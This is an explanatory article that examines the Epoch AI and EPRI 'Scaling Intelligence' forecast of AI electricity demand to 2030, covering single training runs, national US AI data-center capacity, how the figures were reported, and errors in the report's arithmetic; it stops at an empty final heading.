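# Epoch AI and EPRI's "Scaling Intelligence" report on AI power demand through 2030

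## What the report is and what it forecasts

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is a white paper that forecasts how much electric power AI will need through 2030. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a nonprofit founded in 1972 that does research for the electricity industry and works with more than 450 companies in 45 countries. Epoch AI prepared the report under contract to EPRI, with Joshua You and David Owen as principal investigators, according to the paper's last page. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public datasets on AI models, chips and computing clusters, and the forecasts rely heavily on those datasets.

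EPRI has a practical interest in forecasting AI power demand because utilities have to estimate demand well before a new customer arrives. New power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than a data center, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, written for the US Congress by Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026).

The report makes two main forecasts. The first is for the power drawn by a single training run, the months of computation that produce one leading AI model. The largest runs drew about 100 to 150 megawatts (MW) in 2025. Epoch's researchers expect them to reach 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, a range that follows from growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. The second forecast is that the capacity of all AI data centers in the United States will grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than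 50 GW in 2030, assuming the country keeps half of the world's total.

In its web summary of the paper, Epoch AI calls power demand of 4 to 16 GW for the largest training runs "likely", but demand of more than 50 GW for the whole country only "plausible".

### Power, energy and computing

Training is the process in which a model learns patterns from a very large amount of data. It consists of simple calculations, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if everyone on Earth did one such calculation every second, they would need about 400 million years to finish. Companies keep increasing the amount of computation because models have improved fairly predictably with more of it. Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry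 out a task. A good deal of data center computation also goes to experiments that never become products.

The report is about power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. A cluster that draws 100 MW for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours. Spreading the same computation over 200 days would use the same energy but halve the power, so the forecast depends heavily on the length of training runs. Grid planners have to size plants and lines for the highest demand they will face at any one time, and they can't work that out from a yearly energy total.

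"Scaling Intelligence" gives power figures throughout as peak power, the most a data center can draw, including cooling and other building systems. A site with a 100 MW peak will usually draw less, so comparing peak figures with averages from other sources can be misleading. All US data centers together used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 20 GW, but their combined peak capacity was a good deal higher. Epoch's researchers assume 70% utilization when they convert average AI demand into capacity, so 50 GW of AI capacity would draw about 35 GW on average.

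The power used by the computing equipment (IT power) also differs from the power used by the whole building (facility power). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 700 watts. An eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because its other processors, networking and fans also need electricity. In a large cluster, the figure is about 1,500 watts per chip. Colossus, the Memphis data center where Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 3 model, fits that figure, with 100,000 H100s and a peak power of around 150 MW.

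The white paper estimates that cooling and other loads outside the IT equipment add 10 to 30% to IT power demand at large AI data centers, so forecasts of IT power and facility power can differ by that much for the same buildings. Lawson and colleagues give a much higher overhead for data centers in general, with roughly half of the electricity going to IT equipment and another 40% to cooling, but modern AI sites are more efficient than that.

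*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) equates 300 MW with the electricity use of 250,000 US households, so 1 GW corresponds to a little over 800,000. US power plants have a combined capacity of about 1,300 GW. The top of the range for a single run, 16 GW, is 1.2% of that, and 50 GW is just under 4%.

The executive summary gives a different figure, "over 5%" of US generation capacity, and Epoch's web summary has "approach 5%". Neither matches 50 GW, since 5% of capacity is 65 GW. Some of the report's growth paths for the US total reach 60 or 70 GW, which may explain the higher percentage.

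### Why a single run matters to a utility

Fifty gigawatts spread across the country would be a problem for national planning, but the load from a single training run usually falls on one utility, because thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly and companies have usually put them all on one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, a noticeable but manageable load for a city utility. Two years later, Colossus drew about seven times as much and accounted for 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand. A 4 GW load would be roughly 25 times that of Colossus. Ostrovsky puts the largest power plant in the United States at around 7 GW, so more than half of the forecast range for 2030 exceeds what any single plant in the country can generate.

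Companies have much more freedom in choosing where to run inference than where to train models. Each user's request is a separate small job, which they can send to any data center with spare power.

A training run ends after some months, but the chips cost too much to leave idle, so the company uses them for other work. The site keeps drawing power, which makes it a permanent customer for the utility.

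A single training run can now be split across several sites. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and Google has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. If this becomes normal practice, a 4 GW run might be spread over the grid as several loads of 1 GW or less, perhaps in different utilities' territories. Epoch's researchers treat this as a key uncertainty about local effects, but it does not change their estimate of the run's total power.

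The forecast for one training run also bears on the national total. Several companies compete at the frontier, each also needs capacity for inference and experiments, and the largest run uses only a small fraction of all AI computing. If runs reach multiple gigawatts, the industry as a whole would therefore need at least tens of gigawatts, unless its structure changes a great deal.

### What the report leaves out

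The forecasts extrapolate demand without modeling whether anyone can build the power plants, lines and substations to supply it. "Scaling Intelligence" acknowledges that it is not clear whether 10 GW training runs will be feasible by 2030, even if the work is spread over several places. In the web summary, Epoch AI repeats this warning for the upper end of the range and cites its earlier study of bottlenecks, which found that the bottlenecks would still allow runs of over 5 GW.

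"Likely" is an awkward word for the 4 to 16 GW range, because a training run cannot draw power that nobody supplies. The range is best read as the power AI companies would want for their largest runs if computing trends continue. Evidence about power supply gives some support to the low end of the range but very little to the high end.

"Scaling Intelligence" also doesn't assess whether AI models would earn enough to justify what they cost to train, a question it calls "outside the scope of this report". At the current rate of growth, a single training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

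### How the figures travelled

In the joint press release of 11 August 2025, EPRI (2025) led with the claim that training a leading model "could require more than 4 gigawatts" by 2030, followed by the forecast rise in national AI power demand from 5 to more than 50 GW. The release mentions neither the 16 GW figure nor the doubt about supply. The text of the paper's executive summary also omits both, so a reporter had to read far into the body to find them.

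Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said in the release that the energy demands of training were doubling every year, "soon rivaling the output of the largest nuclear power plants". He presumably meant power, as energy per run has grown faster than that because runs have also been getting longer. Arshad Mansoor, EPRI's chief executive, argued for building new infrastructure and designing data centers that can adjust their demand to the state of the grid. EPRI had started a program for such data centers, DCFlex, the year before, with Google, Meta and Nvidia among the founding members, and a forecast of very large loads arriving quickly helps the case for it.

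The release also equated 50 GW with the current total demand of all the world's data centers. The white paper lists that worldwide demand as 47 GW, but this is an annual average, while the 50 GW is a peak.

Trade publications mostly repeated the release's two numbers. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* gives 4 GW and 50 GW, and the American Public Power Association reprinted both along with the two statements. RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) led with the rise from 5 to 50 GW, under a subheading that described the growth as "Sharp but not Unlimited". T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand* (2025) changed the release's "could require" to "is expected to require". It also dropped "historically" from the sentence about training needing large local power supplies, a word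 that hinted this need might change.

Huq (2025), writing for S&P Global, gave the fullest account, including the whole 4 to 16 GW range. Huq also wrote that the individual projections were not robust evidence about the end of the decade and that nobody knew whether the demand could be met, but did repeat the "over 5%" figure.

Two other outlets introduced errors. One is E&E News, where the summary line above Behr's article *AI may need the power equivalent of 50 large nuclear plants* (2025) describes AI as pushing "total U.S. peak electricity needs" to 50 GW. That cannot be right, since the Texas grid alone has peaked at 91 GW, according to *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on building power supply for data centers. Behr correctly gives 50 GW as AI's peak requirement in the article itself.

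Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* makes a subtler mistake, reporting a share of generating capacity as "more than 5% of total U.S. power generation". The two shares differ because most power plants run well below their maximum over a year, while data centers run fairly close to theirs. Fifty gigawatts at 70% utilization would use about 307 terawatt-hours a year, or about 7.5% of U.S. consumption in 2024. The article's claim is therefore true, more or less by accident, but understates the share. The article also lists longer training runs and better hardware among the reasons the higher projections exceed the historical trend, but both reduce peak power. The main forecast is higher chiefly because Epoch expects training runs to lengthen more slowly than before.

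Later official and research publications have cited the forecast for a single training run, some more carefully than others. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, gave 1 to 5 GW for the largest runs in 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) replaced this with the new range, stating that such runs "will need 4–16 gigawatts". In the same paragraph, it describes the US power build-out as likely sufficient for runs of about 10 GW and concludes that energy will probably not hold back scaling before 2030, but this conclusion does not follow for runs above 10 GW.

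*2025 Large Load Literature Review* (Frick and Srinivasan, 2025), a Berkeley Lab survey of more than 90 publications, lists the paper under load forecasting. The survey, funded by the US Department of Energy, repeats the forecasts of 1 to 2 GW for 2028 and "exceed 4 GW" for 2030, again omitting the upper end of the 2030 range. By September 2026, Lawson and colleagues at the Congressional Research Service were citing a newer source on future demand, a 2026 EPRI study that projects all data centers will use 9 to 17% of US electricity in 2030.

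The 50 GW figure has stayed in use longer in journalism. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) extends the rise from 5 to 50 GW at the same pace, reaching 500 GW by 2035. This extension is Horton's own and depends on growth continuing. Epoch's researchers had written that growth in training computation must slow down eventually, "almost certainly by the 2030s".

There seems to be no published critique of the report itself, but Frick and Srinivasan summarize a broader argument that forecasts of data-center demand are too high. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, estimated in November 2025 that US utilities' combined forecast for data centers in 2030, about 90 GW, was too high by roughly 25 GW. London Economics, another consultancy, argued in July 2025 that such projections were probably inflated, partly because developers file duplicate requests for the same project. That objection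 largely doesn't apply to Epoch's work, which starts from chips, computation and investment and uses utility forecasts only as a cross-check. London Economics also pointed to shortages of chips and of equipment for generation and transmission, which are valid objections to the report's forecast because it leaves supply out.

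## The forecast for a single training run

The computation in a training run depends on the power the cluster draws, the computation it delivers per unit of power, and how long it runs. Multiplying the three gives the total, so the growth in power follows from the other growth rates:

power growth = compute growth / (run-length growth × efficiency growth)

Epoch's researchers first tested this formula on past data. Training compute had grown about 4 times a year, runs had lengthened by 26% a year, and chips had become 40% more efficient each year, so power should have grown by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27 times a year. Their direct estimates of power growth are 2.2 times a year since 2018 for the five largest models and 2.1 times a year over 15 years for the ten largest.

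The match is less impressive because the researchers had some choice about which historical rates to use. The 26% figure for run length comes from a broad set of notable models since 2010. Among frontier models alone, runs have lengthened by around 50% a year since 2018, which would make the formula's result 1.9. The paper also cites a 26% growth rate for chip efficiency, and using that with the original 26% for run length gives 2.5. All of these results are close enough to 2 to suggest that the formula is roughly right, but the differences compound. Over five years, power would grow about 25-fold at 1.9 and about 100-fold at 2.5.

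### Training compute

In the forecast, compute grows by a factor of 4.2 each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. This is the rate that Sevilla and Roldán, also at Epoch, measured for frontier models from 2018 to 2024. Grok 3 continued the trend. xAI used roughly 4×10^26 FLOP to train it, about 20 times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years before.

The main argument for extending the rate to 2030 is that it has lasted. Growth was even faster before 2018, at 6.7 times a year, and continued through the shift from image recognition to language models around 2020. The main argument against extending it is that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4 times a year. Epoch's researchers call 4.2 a best guess and extending it to 2030 a simplification.

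Two developments around the start of 2025 led people to doubt the trend. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of Meta's similarly capable Llama 3 405B, on a cluster drawing around 3 MW. If good models need so little compute, companies might stop building enormous clusters. "Scaling Intelligence" argues that better algorithms had already been cutting the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds every year for a decade, and total compute grew anyway because companies used the savings to train better models. Every US hyperscaler also announced large increases in AI investment for 2025 after DeepSeek released its next model, R1. That is decent evidence about the following year or two, but weaker evidence about 2030, when clusters would cost far more and the returns would have to be much larger.

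The other development was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They improve with more inference, so companies might use their chips for that instead of training. But developers also have to train models to reason, and this training works better at larger scale. Total training compute could therefore keep growing even if pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of human-written text, slowed down. A better-trained model can also do the same job with less inference, which gives a company with many users a reason to spend more on training.

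This second argument seems good for total compute, but its implications for the power of one cluster are less clear. Reasoning training may use different infrastructure from pretraining, and the white paper notes in passing that this could make reasoning training easier to spread over several sites. If the two stages run one after the other, peak power also depends on how many chips the larger stage uses at once, which their total compute doesn't determine.

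### Energy efficiency

Epoch's researchers used two estimates of how quickly chips improve in computation per watt. Nine widely used AI chips had improved by 40% a year, with a confidence interval of 30 to 60%, while a broader set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 had improved by 26% a year, with an interval of 23 to 29%. The smaller sample is closer to what frontier developers buy, but the larger one is statistically more reliable, so the researchers averaged the two estimates to get 33%. Computing hardware in general has improved by about 30% a year since 2000, and physical limits on chips are at least a decade away.

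The higher figure, 52%, also assumes a change in number format. Developers trained most models of the early 2020s with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, could in theory double the computation per watt. Spread over five years, a doubling adds about 15% a year to the 33%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because lower precision can make training less effective. Lower precision also raises the output of each chip, so a company could train a bigger model with the same power.

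The forecast holds everything else about the data center constant. Training runs typically achieve only 30 to 40% of their chips' theoretical speed, and the researchers found no clear trend in that share. Cooling offers little room for improvement, since Google could cut its total power use by only about 9% even if it eliminated cooling and all other power use outside the computing equipment.

### Length of training runs

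OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, Meta trained Llama 3 405B for 90 days, and xAI may have trained Grok 3 for about 120 days. Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run among recent large models, at 180 days. Longer runs have kept power demand down, but they can't lengthen indefinitely.

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains why training runs have a maximum useful length. A researcher who must finish a model by a deadline can start early and get more months of computation, or wait and get better hardware. Past a certain length, someone who starts later with better chips and algorithms will have the better model by the deadline. The white paper puts this limit at 14 to 15 months. Runs that lasted 100 days in 2025 and lengthened by 26% a year would reach 400 days in 2031, still just under the limit, so on this argument alone the old trend could continue past 2030. Epoch's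 researchers expect it to slow sooner because companies are under pressure to release new models every few months. They assume run length will grow by 10 to 20% a year. At 15%, runs would last about 200 days in 2030.

Epoch AI has since recalculated the limit with newer estimates of progress in chips and algorithms, and found that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). This supports the forecast that growth will slow, though perhaps slightly later than predicted. A rise from 100 days in 2025 to nine months in 2030 averages 22% a year, just above the top of the assumed range.

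### From growth rates to gigawatts

"Scaling Intelligence" combines the inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each of the three growth rates from its range of uncertainty, puts the values into the formula, and repeats this many times. The median result was growth by a factor of 2.6 a year, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2.2 and 2.9.

This range is fairly narrow, partly because a random draw seldom puts all three inputs at their extremes together. If it did, growth could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.3 times a year. The simulation also covers only uncertainty about the size of each rate, not the chance that a trend ends.

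Turning growth into gigawatts requires a starting point, which comes from a line fitted to the power of the five largest models at each point in time. The researchers shifted the line upward to imitate the largest single run, as a plain average of five models would be too low. The shifted line stands at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. The paper's main text rounds this to "around 100 MW", but only 80 MW reproduces the published range of 4 to 16 GW. Grok 3 drew 150 MW, and starting there nearly doubles every result:

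| Power in early 2025 | 2030 at 2.2x a year | 2030 at 2.6x | 2030 at 2.9x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW (fitted line) | 4.1 GW | 9.5 GW | 16.4 GW |
| 100 MW (rounded figure) | 5.2 GW | 11.9 GW | 20.5 GW |
| 150 MW (Grok 3) | 7.7 GW | 17.8 GW | 30.8 GW |

The fitted line is probably a better starting point for the forecast than a record-breaking run. Such runs tend to be well above the trend and then hold the record for a while, so starting from one means assuming the 2030 record will be just as far above it. That could happen, in which case the largest run would draw nearly twice as much power as the forecast for that growth rate.

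The historic baseline, shown in the 2.2 column, continues the past growth in power without accounting for its causes. The compute-based forecast is higher almost entirely because it assumes training runs will lengthen more slowly than they have in the past. With compute growing 4.2 times a year and efficiency in the middle of its range, the formula gives power growth of 2.6 times a year if runs lengthen by 15% a year, but 2.3 times if they keep lengthening by 26%. The first rate leads to roughly 9 GW by 2030 and the second to less than 6 GW. The other inputs don't raise the forecast, since compute grows at its historical rate and efficiency improves at least as fast as the average of the two historical estimates.

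### Whether companies would enlarge their clusters to compensate

The forecast therefore depends on what companies do when they can no longer lengthen their runs. EPRI's paper raises this objection in a box on the limits of the method. Run length partly determines total compute, so the growth rates of the two aren't independent. A company that stops lengthening its runs could build bigger clusters to keep compute growing at 4.2 times a year, or it could accept slower growth. Epoch AI's web summary describes this as the main uncertainty on the high side of the forecast.

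A slowdown that is modest by the industry's standards would bring the forecast down to the baseline. If power grows 2.2-fold a year, efficiency by 42% and run length by 15%, compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, which is at the bottom of the 90% interval for the historical rate. The baseline therefore deserves about as much weight as the main forecast, even though the paper presents it as the more conservative option.

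Efficiency raises a similar problem, because a company with limited power that gets much better chips might train a larger model and draw as much power as before. The argument for treating the rates separately is that compute has kept growing about fourfold a year through many changes in hardware and methods. That pace may have technical causes, since a larger run also needs more data and more preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare. But runs were getting longer throughout the period covered, so the data can't show what happens when they stop getting longer.

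### The evidence from AI supercomputers

As a more direct cross-check, Epoch's researchers used *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers about 500 large AI clusters from 2019 to 2025. They calculated that the power of the leading clusters grew 1.95 times a year. They also divided the growth in computing speed, 2.5 times a year, by the growth in efficiency, 1.33 times a year, which gave 1.88. Starting from 80 MW, either rate leads to only about 2 GW in 2030, half of the forecast's low end.

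The supercomputer study nevertheless projects that the leading machine will need 9 GW by June 2030. Pilz and colleagues began with Colossus in March 2025, after xAI had doubled it to 200,000 chips and 300 MW. Doubling every 13 months from there gives nearly 9 GW after five and a quarter years. This matches the middle of Epoch's forecast mostly by coincidence, because the study's much higher starting point offsets its slower growth.

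The two also measure different things, since a supercomputer is a whole site and a training run may occupy only part of it. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the computing speed that the largest known training runs required. However, their overall growth rate includes government machines for scientific research, which grew more slowly. The speed of company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and dividing that by efficiency growth gives power growth of about 2.0 times a year. The supercomputer data are therefore a reason to favor the lower half of the forecast, but not a strong one, because they cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

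### The inputs since 2025

Developers publish too little about their latest models for outsiders to check the forecast properly. The table combines figures from the white paper with estimates by Epoch AI and others for five well-known models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Power | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | 22 MW | 90–100 days |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2×10^26, uncertain | not disclosed | not disclosed |
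| Grok 3 | 4×10^26 | 150 MW | about 120 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26, speculative | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 150 MW or more | not disclosed |

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Some newer models very likely used more compute, but their developers haven't released enough information for anyone to be confident.

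Growth seems to have paused in 2025. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which draws on Epoch's estimates. Reasoning training was giving similar gains for much less money, and chips were scarce. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs for months. Josh You, one of the white paper's two principal investigators, told Transformer that he didn't expect a run of that size until 2027, whereas growth of 4.2 times a year from Grok 3 would have produced one before the end of 2025. His estimate covers only pretraining, so total training compute may have fallen less far behind that trend, particularly as reasoning training was by then approaching pretraining in cost.

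Epoch AI expected compute to return to its trend after GPT-5, "though perhaps not for long". By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put compute growth for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. That is faster than 4.2 times a year, but it covers a different period and only language models, so it doesn't show that growth has sped up. With the other inputs at their middle values, the forecast for 2030 is about 21 GW if compute grows 5 times a year and 1.7 GW if it grows 3 times a year.

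Companies' total computing resources give some indirect evidence. Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosed total computing capacity as 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. That capacity roughly tripled each year, slightly faster than the top of the forecast range. OpenAI uses it for inference and experiments as well as training, so the totals are only an upper limit on the power of its largest training run.

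That pace may not last. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it, which they can't do indefinitely. Larger projects also take longer to plan and build, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. A company could still enlarge its biggest runs for a while by giving them more of its chips.

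The efficiency assumption has held up reasonably well. Nvidia's B200 delivers 62% more computation per watt than its predecessor, the H100, after about two years, or 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU improved on the TPU v5e by 67% in just over a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the general rate at roughly 40% a year.

The remaining gain from 8-bit training is harder to estimate. DeepSeek and Nvidia had both trained models at least partly in 8-bit formats before the white paper appeared, but as Pilz and colleagues note, developers usually don't report which format they use. If most frontier developers have already switched, they have already made that gain, and efficiency will grow more slowly unless they move to even lower precision. If efficiency grew 33% a year and the other inputs stayed the same, the middle forecast for 2030 would rise to between 12 and 13 GW.

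Developers now disclose almost nothing about how long their training runs last. The only recent figure comes from a personal blog, where alby13 (2026) reports Elon Musk saying that pretraining xAI's 10-trillion-parameter model takes about two months. The source is weak, and the figure excludes later stages of training. If the figure is right, this run is shorter than the 100 days typical of earlier frontier models, whereas the forecast assumes that runs are getting longer. Shorter runs would increase power demand.

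Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the record power draw for a training run in Epoch's database, which was still "over one hundred megawatts" in August 2026. The historic baseline would have reached about 280 MW by then, and the middle forecast about 360 MW. The record is well below both, but the database includes only runs with enough public information for an estimate, so the true record may be higher. A 360 MW run would have fit easily within OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

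Epoch has not lowered its forecast. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote in Epoch's guide to AI energy use that training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. That is close to 9.5 GW, the middle of the original range.

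## The forecast for all AI data centers in the United States

The national forecast uses a simpler calculation than the forecast for a single training run. Epoch's researchers estimated the capacity of all AI data centers worldwide in 2025, applied several growth rates to it, and assumed that half of the resulting capacity would be in the United States.

### The starting point

The forecast starts from 10 GW of AI data center capacity worldwide, including 5 GW in the US. The worldwide figure comes mainly from RAND, a research organization, which estimated that AI servers used 15% of data centers' electricity in 2024. Data centers used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, an average of 47 GW, so AI averaged about 7 GW. At 70% utilization, that requires 10 GW of capacity. RAND separately estimated total AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also estimated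 AI's share of data center electricity at 15%, using chip shipment data.

Epoch's own chip count gives a lower estimate. The Nvidia and Google chips sold by mid-2024 had the computing power of about 4 million H100s, which would need 6 GW at 1,500 watts each. EPRI's white paper extrapolates this to about 9 GW in early 2025, based on installed computing power doubling every ten months. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so power use grows more slowly than computing power. Including the 40% yearly efficiency gain that the researchers use elsewhere lowers the estimate to just under 8 GW. The estimates therefore range from about 8 to 11 GW, and 10 GW is a reasonable round number.

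The evidence for the 50% US share is less direct. The country had 75% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer dataset, but that dataset may miss a lot of capacity elsewhere, especially in China. The IEA puts the US share of electricity use by all data centers at 45%. The share for AI is probably higher, since most leading developers are American and US export controls limit China's access to chips. BloombergNEF's newer *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) includes a scenario based on chip sales in which 64% of the AI capacity added worldwide between 2023 and 2033 goes to the US. With that share, 100 GW worldwide would mean 64 GW in the US instead of 50.

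The 5 GW figure can also be checked without a worldwide total. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts US data center electricity use in 2024 at 177 to 192 TWh and AI's share at 15 to 25%. At 70% utilization, these ranges imply 4 to 8 GW of AI capacity.

### Four growth rates

| Method | Yearly growth | Worldwide in 2030 | US in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
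| Chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Hyperscaler spending, 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Hyperscaler spending, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

The first method starts from the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips, which was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing this by the annual growth in efficiency, a factor of 1.4, gives 1.64, or 64% more electrical power each year.

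The 70% rate comes from Epoch's 2024 study of bottlenecks, which estimated that manufacturers could raise AI chip output by 30 to 100% a year, with 70% as the middle case. Customers might order fewer chips than manufacturers could make. Over five years, growth of 30% a year would bring US capacity to 19 GW, and growth of 100% a year would bring it to 160 GW.

The other two methods estimate power from spending. Bloomberg had reported that hyperscalers would invest up to $371 billion in AI data centers in 2025. If half went to chips, it would buy about 5 million of Nvidia's B200s, which draw close to 2,000 watts each, so a year's spending could pay for about 10 GW. The researchers expected power per dollar to stay about the same, because chips were improving at similar rates per watt and per dollar. One method assumes that spending will keep growing by 40% a year. The other uses Bloomberg Intelligence's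 forecast of $525 billion in 2032, which implies growth of only 5% a year but still adds 10 to 13 GW of capacity annually.

"Scaling Intelligence" describes the results as "broadly similar" in its executive summary, although the highest is more than twice the lowest. The results are also far from independent, because all four methods use the same 10 GW baseline and 50% US share. An error in either would shift every result. The spending methods also use the same conversion from dollars to gigawatts. Chip sales and hyperscaler spending largely record the same purchases, since hyperscalers buy a large part of Nvidia's output. The methods differ mainly in their assumptions about how long the investment boom will last.

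So far, spending has grown much faster than either path. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were set to increase that by 75% in 2026. That would be about $700 billion, well above the Bloomberg Intelligence figure for 2032. The IEA's total includes some non-AI spending, but the 30 GW result now looks much too low unless investment falls sharply.

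### Errors in the arithmetic

The most important error is in the 40% row, the only one that produces exactly 50 GW. The accompanying text has total capacity growing 40% a year along with spending, which would give 54 GW worldwide and 27 GW in the US. But spending pays for additions to capacity, so it is the yearly additions that should grow by 40%. A footnote does use additions, starting with 14 GW in 2025 and continuing through 2029:

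10 + 14 + 19.6 + 27.4 + 38.4 + 53.8 = 163 GW

Half of that is 82 GW. The published 100 GW matches neither calculation. Starting with the 10 GW that the 2025 budget could buy seems more sensible, and gives 119 GW worldwide and 60 GW in the US. If each year's spending takes another year to become working capacity, the US figure falls to about 40 GW. The headline forecast of 50 GW still holds up, since it is in the middle of the corrected results and both chip-based methods give higher figures, but the row supports it less precisely than it appears to.

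The other errors don't change the forecast. One passage gives current US demand as 10 GW, which is the worldwide figure. The figure of "over 5%" of US generating capacity should be 3.8%. A table of cross-checks gives two capacity ranges for the same Berkeley Lab forecast for 2028, 45–90 GW and 74–132 GW. Different utilization assumptions probably explain most of the gap, because converting the second range from 50% utilization to 70% gives 53–94 GW.

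The same table lists 30 GW for the US under the IEA's 2025 forecast but doesn't show how the researchers derived that figure. The IEA expected demand from AI data centers to quadruple by 2030, and quadrupling 5 GW gives only 20 GW. As a cross-check, the IEA's forecast was therefore lower than the table indicates.

### Training, inference and experiments

How companies divide their computing between training, inference and research experiments affects where the 50 GW will go, because inference is less tied to particular sites. According to a US Department of Energy report cited in the white paper, companies could also shift inference away from strained grids hour by hour when users don't need an immediate answer. The 50 GW would therefore be easier to accommodate if most of it were used for inference rather than training.

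The white paper had little evidence on the split between training and inference. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Google reported in 2022 that inference had used 60% of its machine-learning energy over three years, and Facebook reported a split of 70% inference, 20% training and 10% experiments. Both disclosures predate the rapid growth of chatbots. A theoretical analysis by Erdil (2024) suggested that developers should spend similar amounts on training and inference, because more of one can partly replace the other.

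Newer evidence shows that "training" budgets cover much more than final training runs. Ostrovsky reports that these runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Training and research made up two-thirds of OpenAI's 2024 budget, so final runs might have been less than a sixth of all its computing. Most experiments are presumably much smaller than a final run, so companies could spread them over more sites.

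The split also shows some tension between the white paper's two forecasts. Grok 3's 150 MW was 1.5% of the 10 GW worldwide baseline. A run of 4 to 16 GW would be 4 to 16% of 100 GW, because the white paper forecasts that the largest run will grow faster than the industry. A company with 20% of the world's capacity in 2030 would have 20 GW. A 4 GW run would use 20% of its chips, but a 16 GW run would use 80% of them for months, leaving little for customers or experiments. If 100 GW is about right, the lower half of the range for a single run is more believable.

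### Thirty gigawatts of chips

Epoch AI has since estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, three times the white paper's baseline. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

About a third of the 20 GW difference comes from the later date. The baseline is for early 2025, and a year of growth at 64 to 70% would raise it to 16 or 17 GW. The larger allowance for overhead adds about 3 GW. Epoch's earlier chip count allowed 1,500 watts for each 700-watt H100, a multiplier of 2.1, and changing that to 2.5 raises the total by 17%.

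That leaves about 10 GW, which the published figures don't break down. The newer count includes chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei as well as Nvidia and Google. It covers chips sold, whether or not they were running, and assumes they all draw their full rated power at once. RAND's figure started from electricity use, so it depends on the assumed utilization. At 50% utilization rather than 70%, the same electricity use would have implied 14 GW of capacity, not 10. Sales may also have grown faster in 2025 than at the white paper's rates.

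Thirty gigawatts is therefore an upper estimate of what AI data centers could draw at the end of 2025, and starting from a high estimate lowers the growth needed to reach the 2030 forecast. If half of those chips were in the US, capacity there would have to grow only 35% a year to go from 15 GW to 50 GW by the start of 2030.

In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continued. Reaching that from 15 GW would require growth of 46% a year if "end of the decade" means the end of 2030, or 61% if it means the end of 2029. Ostrovsky also describes data center power requirements as roughly doubling every year, which would produce 240 GW by the end of 2029, so reaching only 100 GW would mean growth had slowed considerably.

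### Newer forecasts for all data centers

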